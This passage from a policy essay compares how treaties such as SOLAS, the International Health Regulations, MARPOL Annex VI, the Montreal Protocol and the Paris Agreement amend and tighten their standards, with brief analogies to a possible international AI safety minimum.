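However, losing access hurts some states much more than others. The EU's country-wide aviation safety bans on Liberia and Sierra Leone name no individual airlines, which suggests that the two countries lost little trade. Russia has a large home market, and EU sanctions had already closed European airspace to its airlines in 2022, so a safety ban gave it little new reason to change.

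The threat of losing market access is weakest against the state that controls the market. Suppose state 4 has the market that everyone wants, and it rejects a floor of 5. The other members could shut out its airlines, but they would lose passengers and routes themselves. If state 4 leaves and admits airlines without a safety test, state 3 can leave too without losing access to that market. The total falls back to 30. A country that hosts the leading AI developers would be in a similar position, because governments that refused its models would deprive their own companies of them.

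## Changing treaties by ratification or by silence

Market bans and assistance can change a government's mind about a stricter rule, but often a government has not taken a position because the amendment is waiting behind other business in a ministry or parliament. The treaty's amendment procedure then determines whether a state that does nothing keeps the old rule, as under ratification, or is bound by the new one, as at ICAO.

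### The default rule

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for amending a treaty that has no amendment procedure of its own. Under Article 40, every party may take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The original text still governs relations between a party that has accepted the amendment and one that has not. A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty unless it declares otherwise, but the original text governs its relations with parties that have not accepted the amendment.

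One advantage of this rule is that members can stay without accepting an amendment, so ratification doesn't drive them out. In the earlier example of ten states, suppose states 3 to 10 belong to a treaty with a floor of 3, which gives a total protection of 24. They negotiate an amendment that raises the floor to 5, and only states 5 to 10 ratify it. States 3 and 4 continue to supply 3 each, so the total is (6 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 36. If the new floor had replaced the old one for everybody, states 3 and 4 would have left and the total would have been 30.

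Most large treaties, however, also require a certain share of the parties, often two-thirds, to ratify an amendment before it takes effect. If the eight members proposed a floor of 7, only states 7 to 10 would accept it. They make up half the membership, so the amendment would never take effect, and even those four would owe one another nothing beyond the old floor. An amendment also fails if enough governments agree with it but too few ratify it.

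### Two nuclear amendments

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, mainly required states to guard nuclear material against theft during international transport. On 8 July 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, ten years and ten months later. It needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and that threshold rose as more states joined the original convention, reaching 102 of 152 parties by 2016.

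Opposition does not explain why the amendment took so long to take effect. The United States supported it and the Senate approved it in 2008, but Congress did not pass the criminal laws needed to carry it out until June 2015, a month before the government ratified it. When the amendment finally took effect, about 50 parties had not ratified it and were still bound only by the 1980 text. The gaps in those countries matter more than the average level of protection because theft of nuclear material, like theft of a dangerous model's weights, is a weakest-link risk.

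Switzerland's attempt to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civilian nuclear power plants, failed before ratification. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed requiring that plants be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid radioactive releases that would cause long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Countries would also have had to apply these aims to their existing plants, which is expensive for a country with many old reactors. In 2014 the parties voted to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 but could not agree on the amendment, which the United States and Russia opposed, and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus.

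The declaration is not legally binding. It keeps the Swiss aim for new plants, but instead of the strict rule Switzerland wanted for existing ones, it asks only for regular safety assessments and reasonably practicable improvements. A binding amendment would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, and it would not have bound the governments that opposed it. The declaration applied to every party on the day they adopted it, and the parties agreed to report on it at their regular review meetings.

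### Ship safety before and after 1974

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for merchant ships under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It is the best test of what changing a treaty's amendment procedure can do, because the procedure changed while the subject and the organisation stayed the same.

Governments agreed on amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none received it. IMO adds that under such rules an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force, especially if the convention had many parties.

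Governments solved this by writing a new treaty. The SOLAS Convention of 1974 incorporated all six amendments and needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage to enter into force. It did so on 25 May 1980, so the 1966 rules took about 14 years to become binding. The states that ratified it probably had no serious objection to the amendments, even though they had failed to accept them one at a time.

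The new convention also contained a new procedure for amending its technical rules, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces in full. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to SOLAS may attend and vote, even if they do not belong to IMO. Adoption needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least one-third of all parties must be present.

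Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee chooses a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends for every party that has not objected. The shortest possible wait is therefore 18 months, and IMO says amendments generally take 18 to 24 months.

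Suppose SOLAS had 150 parties. If only 50 attended the meeting, 34 votes would be enough to adopt an amendment. Stopping it afterwards would take objections from 51 governments, whereas the old procedure required 100 to accept it. Stopping an ICAO Standard is harder still, since a majority of all members must disapprove it.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to states with large ship registers. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of the world's tonnage, so a few states could block a rule that most governments want. The test protects the big registers, but it also protects the rule's effectiveness, because a safety rule that most ships did not have to follow would achieve little.

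The procedure has regularly produced stricter rules. i-law's list has 58 entries for amendments that governments adopted between 1981 and 2018, each with a date of entry into force, though a few entries divide one decision into parts with different dates. Some amendments followed disasters. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in March 1987, killing 193 people, IMO's members adopted new rules for such ferries in April 1988. The rules took effect on 22 October 1989, 18 months after adoption and 31 months after the accident.

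Some amendments take longer. Governments adopted four sets of amendments at separate meetings between May 2016 and May 2018, and all four took effect on 1 January 2020, about three and a half years after the first was adopted. A single date makes preparation easier for shipowners and national authorities, which addresses one of the complaints about ICAO's frequent amendments. The delay was acceptable because IMO's members chose it themselves, whereas under the old procedure it depended on how quickly the slowest ministries acted.

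### Objecting alone under SOLAS

A government that cannot get a third of the parties to object can still object on its own behalf, and the amendment then does not bind it. But the other parties no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on matters the amendment covers, so their ports could inspect the ships instead of relying on the ships' papers.

SOLAS accommodates states that need more time by letting any government exempt itself from an amendment before it takes effect. The exemption lasts up to one year, or longer if the committee allowed this when it adopted the amendment, and the other parties must continue to accept the government's certificates during that time. This helps separate states that cannot comply yet from states that would rather not, a problem that ICAO's differences leave open. A SOLAS exemption ends automatically, while an ICAO difference can last indefinitely.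 A reluctant government can also use the exemption, but only for the same limited period.

Few governments appear to have used either option. Among the 58 entries, i-law notes one objection, which the United Kingdom lodged in December 1993 against amendments to the chapter on ship construction. It also notes that a 1992 amendment took effect for Egypt a year later than for others, and that Panama had a one-year exemption from a 1994 rule. The list may not record every case. When France joined, it declared that the penalty of refusing its ships' certificates on this ground would be contrary to international law.

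SOLAS still requires two-thirds of its parties to expressly accept changes to its articles and the first chapter of its annex, and those changes bind only the parties that accept them. Governments thus kept ratification for the framework and let silence count as acceptance only for technical rules, much as the Chicago Convention does with its Annexes.

The second limit is that, unless an amendment says otherwise, a rule about a ship's structure applies only to ships whose construction begins after the rule takes effect. This spares owners the expense of rebuilding their fleets, so their governments have less reason to object. It also delays full protection for a long time, since merchant ships often sail for 25 years or more. A similar exemption for existing models in an AI agreement would cause a much shorter delay, because developers replace their leading models far more quickly than shipowners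 replace ships.

States may still ignore an amendment that is in force. IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, and the state whose flag a ship flies is mainly responsible for its safety. *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* (Abashidze, 2025) reports that any state can register ships on its own terms, and that attempts to define the "genuine link" that international law requires between a ship and its flag have failed. IMO therefore audits how governments carry out its rules, and these audits have been mandatory for its members since January 2016. The SOLAS record shows that silence can turn an agreed text into law within two years, but it doesn't measure how much safer ships became as a result.

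### The 2024 health amendments

The International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to detect disease outbreaks and report serious ones to the World Health Organization (WHO). Objectors have less collective power under the IHR than under SOLAS, because an amendment takes effect for every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time, however many others reject it.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments submitted more than 300 proposed changes. They cut these down to a much smaller package, which the World Health Assembly, the meeting of all WHO members, adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024. The package defines a "pandemic emergency", creates a financing mechanism and an implementation committee, and provides for digital health documents. WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Governments had ten months to object, until 19 July 2025,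 and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. In a joint statement published that day by HHS, the US health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments were vague, had been written without adequate public input, and would let WHO directives influence American health policy. The United States was already leaving WHO, but if it had stayed silent, the stricter rules would have bound it "regardless of our withdrawal", as the two secretaries put it.

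The table shows which version of the Regulations applied to each of the 197 parties, according to *Update from the World Health Organization*, a post-December 2025 presentation by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes.

| Version in force | Parties | Which |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 | All others |
| With the 2014 and 2022 amendments | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
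| With the 2014 amendments only | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The table can be read as a success for amendment by silence. A year after notification, the new text applied to 93 per cent of the parties, and the United States remained a party to the older version even as it left WHO. Under a two-thirds ratification rule, 132 governments would have had to complete their domestic procedures before anything changed. WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, does require ratification, by 60 parties. When governments adopted it, they still had to negotiate an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens before anyone could sign.

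But the exceptions include some of the most populous and best-equipped countries in the Americas and Europe. This is serious for outbreaks, since diseases cross borders regardless of which rules a state follows. The European Union also failed to keep its members together. In June 2025 it invited them to accept the amendments without reservations on matters under common EU rules (European Union (2025)), yet five EU members appear in the lower two rows of the table.

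The four countries in the last row had rejected the 2022 amendments, which mainly shortened the period for objecting to future changes from 18 months to ten and the period before a change takes effect from 24 months to 12. The four kept the longer periods. This is presumably why New Zealand rejected the 2024 package only in 2026, and the package could not yet have taken effect for any of the four at the time of the presentation. A group of states can therefore speed up its own procedure by silence, while those that object stay on the slower schedule for every later amendment.

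A government's silence is weak evidence of whether it is ready to comply. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, welcomed the amendments but described implementing them and building the necessary capacity as the real challenge. A government that took no decision in 2025 has the same legal duties as one that had already prepared.

### The shipping emissions vote

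The United States used its right to reject the health amendments and let the other parties go ahead with them, but it tried to stop IMO's emissions rules for everyone. In April 2025 IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit for each unit of energy they use, and the limits would tighten between 2028 and 2035. Ships that missed the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries cut emissions from their shipping.

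After approval, the framework still had to be adopted as an amendment to Annex VI, the air pollution section of MARPOL, the international convention against pollution from ships. According to ENGINE, a news service on marine fuels, only the 108 parties to Annex VI can vote on adoption, which needs two-thirds of those present and voting. Governments then have ten months to object. The amendment takes effect six months later unless one-third of the parties, or states with half of the world's shipping tonnage, have objected.

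The IMO called an extraordinary session for 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. In the days before the session, the US government threatened countries that supported the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. Market access had helped to raise standards in aviation, but here the US used it to oppose a stricter standard.

On the second day, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which would have required two-thirds of the parties to confirm their acceptance in writing, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. The US and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive measure. Most countries that spoke, including Denmark, Canada, Australia and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Supporters of the framework said they had designed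 it with tacit acceptance in mind and that nobody had questioned this before. China had backed the framework the day before but seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

Under both procedures, about a third of the parties can stop an amendment, but a government that does nothing counts towards that third only under explicit acceptance. With 108 parties, explicit acceptance needs 72 governments, so 37 can prevent it. Under tacit acceptance, 36 must object. If the countries in the April vote were all parties to Annex VI and held to their positions, the 16 opponents would have been 20 short of blocking the framework under tacit acceptance. The 63 supporters would have been nine short of bringing it into force by explicit acceptance, and some of them would have needed years to get it through their parliaments. Tonnage could have changed either result.

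The committee chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found that the majority favoured the existing rules, and referred the matter to a drafting group. The framework never came to a vote. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025). China and India voted to adjourn. Japan and South Korea abstained, as did Greece and Cyprus, although the EU supported the framework. The adjournment needed only a simple majority, but if the 49 who opposed it had voted to adopt the framework and the 57 had voted against, the supporters would have had 46 per cent, well below the two-thirds needed for adoption.

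IMO (2025) announced that members would spend the 12 months working towards consensus. The United States instead hardened its position. In a paper of 6 March 2026, it called on IMO to "end consideration" of the framework and insisted that any alternative contain no carbon tax, levy or multilateral fund, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). The United States also repeated its demand for explicit acceptance.

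The committee began another meeting on Monday 30 November 2026, and the extraordinary session was due to resume on Friday 4 December. On the opening morning, IMO gave that Friday to the ordinary meeting instead, which ruled out a vote (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). Members agreed only on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

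The outline is also weaker than the framework, which had two sets of limits, a base level and a stricter one, with the price of remedial units depending on how far a ship fell short. The outline starts with a single set, which would divide into two at an unspecified date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A shipping company could also meet its obligations by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions and earn a return on them, so in effect it could profit from missing its target. Members are considering a gradual start followed by steeper cuts, with periodic reviews based on data such as the supply of clean fuels. That would be a slower ratchet, provided the reviews could only tighten the limits. If reviews can also relax them, each one will give opponents another chance to weaken the limits.

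The result is close to what Underdal's law predicts. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries and says most countries backed the framework's core design, including the two levels and the fund. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. Members still have to write guidelines and set up verification and certification, and he feared a narrow win would complicate this work. Before members approved the outline, Tonga attached a statement to the draft, warning that the outline would only postpone the main disputes until the next session. The Pacific island states had already given up their first choice, a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

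Tacit acceptance did not cause the failure, because the framework never reached that stage. The procedure was still working for other rules. In spring 2026, the same committee adopted an amendment to the same annex that makes the North-East Atlantic an area with stricter limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot-like particles, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*. IMO had set limits of this kind before, but it had never put a price on emissions and collected money for an international fund, as the framework would.

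Objecting only for itself, as it had done with the health amendments, would have given the United States little protection under MARPOL. A state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that rule, and parties must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than others in their ports. American ships would have faced the emissions rules in every port that applied them, and American exporters would have paid higher freight rates on foreign ships. Rejecting the health amendments had no comparable consequences for the United States.

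Limiting the right to opt out keeps a rule uniform, but it also gives governments more reason to fight the rule's adoption. Tacit acceptance strengthens this incentive because governments know that an adopted text will almost certainly become law, so the adoption vote is their last real chance to stop it.

### Whether silence is consent

The main objection to tacit acceptance is that it takes decisions away from parliaments. A legislature approves a convention once, and governments can then add to the country's duties by doing nothing, perhaps decades later. Citizens may hear of a new rule only after the deadline for objecting has passed. The US paper on shipping argued that a procedure which assumes a state's support unless the state says otherwise "is not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue."

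Supporters of tacit acceptance reply that states agreed to it. The parliaments that approved SOLAS or MARPOL also approved the clause on amendments, and each government keeps the right to object. According to Argus Media, Dominguez told reporters that the convention allows both tacit and explicit acceptance and that tacit acceptance had served IMO well. Brazil's delegate at the October session said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and the record of the 1960 SOLAS Convention supports this.

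The reply seems legally sufficient, but whether it is politically sufficient depends on what the parliaments thought they were approving. A legislature that agreed to let rules on lifeboats and ferry doors change by silence had reason to expect more rules of that kind, but less reason to expect a charge on fuel and an international fund. Several delegations argued in late 2026 that mandatory contributions fall outside MARPOL Annex VI. The United States had an obvious tactical motive for demanding explicit acceptance, since it wanted the framework to fail and made the demand only days before the expected vote, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

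During the October session, supporters of the framework warned that changing the acceptance rule for it could hamper future rule-making at IMO. But using tacit acceptance for contested measures also carries a risk. If governments come to see it as a way to push through measures that their parliaments would reject, they may refuse it for ordinary safety rules too.

The consent objection also applies to refusals. McLennan (2026) reports in *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* that New Zealand's health and foreign ministers rejected the health amendments without cabinet approval and gave different reasons. The health minister said New Zealand had not completed the necessary domestic processes. In the United States, two cabinet secretaries announced the rejection. A short deadline can therefore let a few ministers decide whether to accept or reject an amendment.

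National law can restore parliament's role if there is time. Germany's constitution requires legislation to approve the health amendments, and the cabinet adopted the bill on 16 July 2025, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. That was three days before the deadline for rejecting the amendments, so parliament had little chance of finishing its work while Germany could still reject them. In Britain, health department officials led a cross-government review during the ten months allowed for rejection, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament, and the amendments then took effect without a British objection.

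Ten months was too short for Germany to pass a statute, but long enough for British officials to complete a review. The 18 months that applied before the 2022 amendments would have given the German parliament until March 2026. This conflict would be sharper for an international AI minimum, because developers often replace their leading models in less than ten months. A rule that waited for every parliament would often take effect after the models it was written for had gone out of use. A compromise modeled on SOLAS would let the rule take effect on time for most states, while a government whose parliament had not finished could exempt itself for one year without penalty.

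## How the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement tighten targets

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can bring forward the date by which countries must stop making a listed chemical. Parliaments don't have to ratify the change, and governments can't reject it afterwards, as they can with international shipping and health rules. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, each state sets its own target, and other states can only urge it to do more.

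In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Protocol now has 198 parties.

### Adjustments and amendments

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the schedule for an already listed chemical through an adjustment. A proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds all parties and takes effect six months after the UN notifies them,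 unless they choose another date.

Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes. The developing countries could cast these alone, but the proposal would still fail if only 15 of the 40 developed countries supported it. The developed countries, even if united, would need the support of 60 developing ones. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. That favoured large consumers, much as the tonnage test in SOLAS favours large ship registers. The parties agreed to replace this rule in 1990, when they were trying to persuade more developing countries to join.

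In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably still affects the talks, because a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. It could then avoid the adjustment only by withdrawing from the whole Protocol, which takes a year's notice.

Adding a chemical to the list is harder because it requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The London amendment, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, entered into force in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting.

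Once a state has ratified an amendment that adds new chemicals, later adjustments can tighten that state's limits on them without another ratification. In 2007, for example, the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs, temporary replacements for CFCs, ten years earlier than planned.

### CFCs from 1987 to 1996

In its last step, the original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level. This step applied "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority, so governments needed a vote only to stop the cut. The parties then tightened the schedule twice by adjustment.

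| Meeting | Interim cuts from the 1986 level | Full phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | No date |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

Under the final schedule, developed countries had to end their CFC use two and a half years before the original text would have made them halve it. They could still make CFCs for a few uses that the parties considered essential, such as asthma inhalers.

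Both the evidence and the technology had changed since 1987. When governments agreed the Protocol, scientists had not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported two years earlier. Aircraft measurements that autumn tied it to chlorine from CFCs. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them.

Article 6 of the Protocol gives governments a regular occasion to act on such news by requiring them to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third technology and costs. The technology panel, which includes engineers from industry, tells governments which uses of a chemical have a working substitute. With similar advice, ICAO might have avoided setting some of the deadlines that the United States called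 unachievable from the outset.

### Delay, money and trade limits

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more refrigerators. The Protocol let a developing country follow the limits ten years late if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. For the main CFCs, the parties counted the ten years from the London timetable, not the faster Copenhagen one. Developing countries therefore had until 2010 to stop, 14 years after developed countries.

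Like a SOLAS exemption, a grace period ends on a date that all parties know in advance. In the earlier example of ten states and a floor of 5, suppose states 1 to 4 have ten years to comply and provide as much protection as they can tolerate until then. Total protection is 40 during the grace period and 50 afterwards. The figure of 50 assumes that those four states become willing to meet the floor. If nothing makes compliance easier, the grace period only postpones their departure.

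The parties therefore agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Fund.

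The Fund's latest budget is well below what the technology panel recommended. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported before the vote. The secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate, and the leftover money suggests that a shortage of funds was not the only thing slowing projects. Still, governments are offering less new money just before limits on a newer group of chemicals begin to apply to India and several other countries in 2028.

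The Protocol also penalises staying out. Article 4 bans parties from importing controlled chemicals from non-parties and from exporting to them, and it restricts trade in products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. The parties can exempt a non-party that shows it is meeting the limits.

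### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so the parties needed an amendment to control them. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). A two-thirds rule would have required at least 130. The low threshold let willing states start early but did not bind the others. *Decision XXXV/25* (2023) recorded 155 ratifications in October 2023, and *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 in November 2025. By November 2026 there were 176, or 89 per cent of the parties, according to allAfrica. Ten years after the Kigali meeting, 22 parties remained outside, including Algeria, the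 Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan. An adjustment would have bound all of them within about a year.

The amendment also goes further than the CFC rules in setting different limits for different countries.

| Group | First limit | Final cut from its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Other developing countries, including India and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

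Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Trade limits can't explain this, because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties doesn't start until 2033.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each party decides its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and files a new one every five years. The agreement sets no emissions limit for any country. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Parties must file pledges but are not legally obliged to achieve them.

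Between rounds of pledges, the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. *GST in NDCs* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, calls the combination of pledges and reviews a "ratchet mechanism". The name only partly fits, because a government can strengthen its pledge at any time, but the agreement's compliance committee has no power to punish it for filing a weak one.

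A new pledge can go further than the last and still let a country cut emissions more slowly. Suppose a country promised in 2020 to cut its emissions from 100 units to 70 by 2030, or 3 units a year. If it now promises to reach 60 by 2035, its target is lower, but it has to cut only 2 units a year after 2030.

Something like this happened in the latest round, in which most countries set targets for 2035. *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026), from the International Energy Agency, finds that the new pledges imply yearly cuts no stronger than those in the 2030 pledges. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses national targets, reached a similar result by another method. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as it estimated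 a year earlier.

Most countries had still not filed their climate pledges by August 2025, though the deadline was 10 February, according to C2ES's *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025). By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had filed, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. That is about 86 per cent of the parties, close to the share that has ratified Kigali, but a state that ratifies Kigali accepts a schedule that the parties negotiated together, while a state that files a climate pledge decides for itself what to promise.

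The UN's climate secretariat analysed the pledges that 154 parties had filed by the end of August. If these governments keep them, world emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below the 2019 level, or 9 per cent below if they also meet targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 per cent.

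The UN Environment Programme estimates a larger cut of 11 to 15 per cent, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but it measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. If emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, their average rate since 2016, a 6 per cent cut from 2019 equals a cut of about 10 per cent from 2025. The different starting years therefore probably explain most of the gap between the two estimates.

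### The American exit and the Antalya conference

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, for the second time. Being free to set its own target wasn't enough to keep it in. Leaving also carried no automatic penalty, because the agreement doesn't restrict trade with non-parties. Climate Action Tracker calculated that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming in 2100. The figure leaves out any effect on other governments, which may promise less if the United States promises nothing. The United States remains in the Montreal Protocol and ratified its Kigali Amendment in 2022.

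The parties to the UN climate treaties never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. This limited what the remaining parties could do at the Antalya conference when they disagreed. The hosts proposed a "pact" that lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. In Underdal's account, the least enthusiastic party limits what the others can agree on. In Antalya, the more ambitious parties could block a weak text, but they could not outvote the others to adopt a stronger one.

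After the conference, the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, argued that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges (Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*).

The comparison probably gives the Paris Agreement too much credit. A similar claim about 2035 emissions, in Stiell's *Message to parties and observers*, takes its pre-Paris baseline from three high-emission scenarios in which governments do little or nothing about the climate. Some governments would have acted without a treaty, and the falling price of solar panels and batteries would have cut emissions anyway. Climate Action Tracker also describes collective climate action as stalled for five consecutive years, so the agreement's latest round added little.

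### Why ozone limits tightened faster

Substitutes for CFCs became available quickly and at falling cost, which made each tighter date easier to accept. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, came under the same treaty, with the same voting rule, Fund and expert panels, but some growers had no good replacement. The parties agreed by adjustment that developed countries would stop using it in 2005, but the date didn't hold where substitutes were poor. The parties granted exemptions for "critical uses", and in 2005 the United States alone received permission to use more than a third as much as it had in 1991.

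Cheap substitutes have not been enough to tighten climate targets much, though. According to Stiell, more than 90 per cent of new renewable power projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do, yet the latest climate pledges barely steepened planned emissions cuts. Fossil fuels also power cars, furnaces and heating systems that will last for decades, and many governments depend on fossil fuel income.

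The small number of producers also helped. About two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, mostly in rich countries, and the largest of them expected to sell the replacements. Once they faced limits at home, they had reason to want the same limits on their competitors. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from almost every business and household. Frontier AI is like the CFC industry in that only a few companies train the most capable models, but those companies have no substitute to sell in place of a dangerous capability.

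Governments could also measure what they had promised to limit. The Protocol counts a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so officials could check customs records and a few factories instead of millions of refrigerators. Scientists can check the totals independently by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have been, and later traced much of the excess in emissions to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

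The method works less well for HFC-23, a by-product that chemical plants release rather than sell. Measurements still show more of it in the air than governments report, and in November 2026 the parties agreed only to ask for more analysis and voluntary data sharing. The problem would be harder for an AI minimum, because regulators could count the computing power a company uses for training but have no unit like the tonne for how dangerous a model is.

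Scholars disagree about how much the treaty itself contributed. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) argues that the early cuts in CFCs were roughly what governments would have made anyway in their own interest. If so, the 1987 agreement had little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) similarly reports that US officials expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. Both arguments fit the later stages less well, because developing countries phased out CFCs even though they expected less benefit and could not easily pay the costs.

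Researchers disagree about whether money or the threat to trade mattered more for those countries. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, gives much of the credit to the trade limits, because they made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. But China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create the Fund, which fits the view that the Fund was decisive. The ban on imports from non-parties began in the same year, 1990, so the order in which countries joined can't separate the two effects. Trade threats that work are also seldom carried out, so researchers have little to measure.

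## How AI agreements and proposals provide for revision

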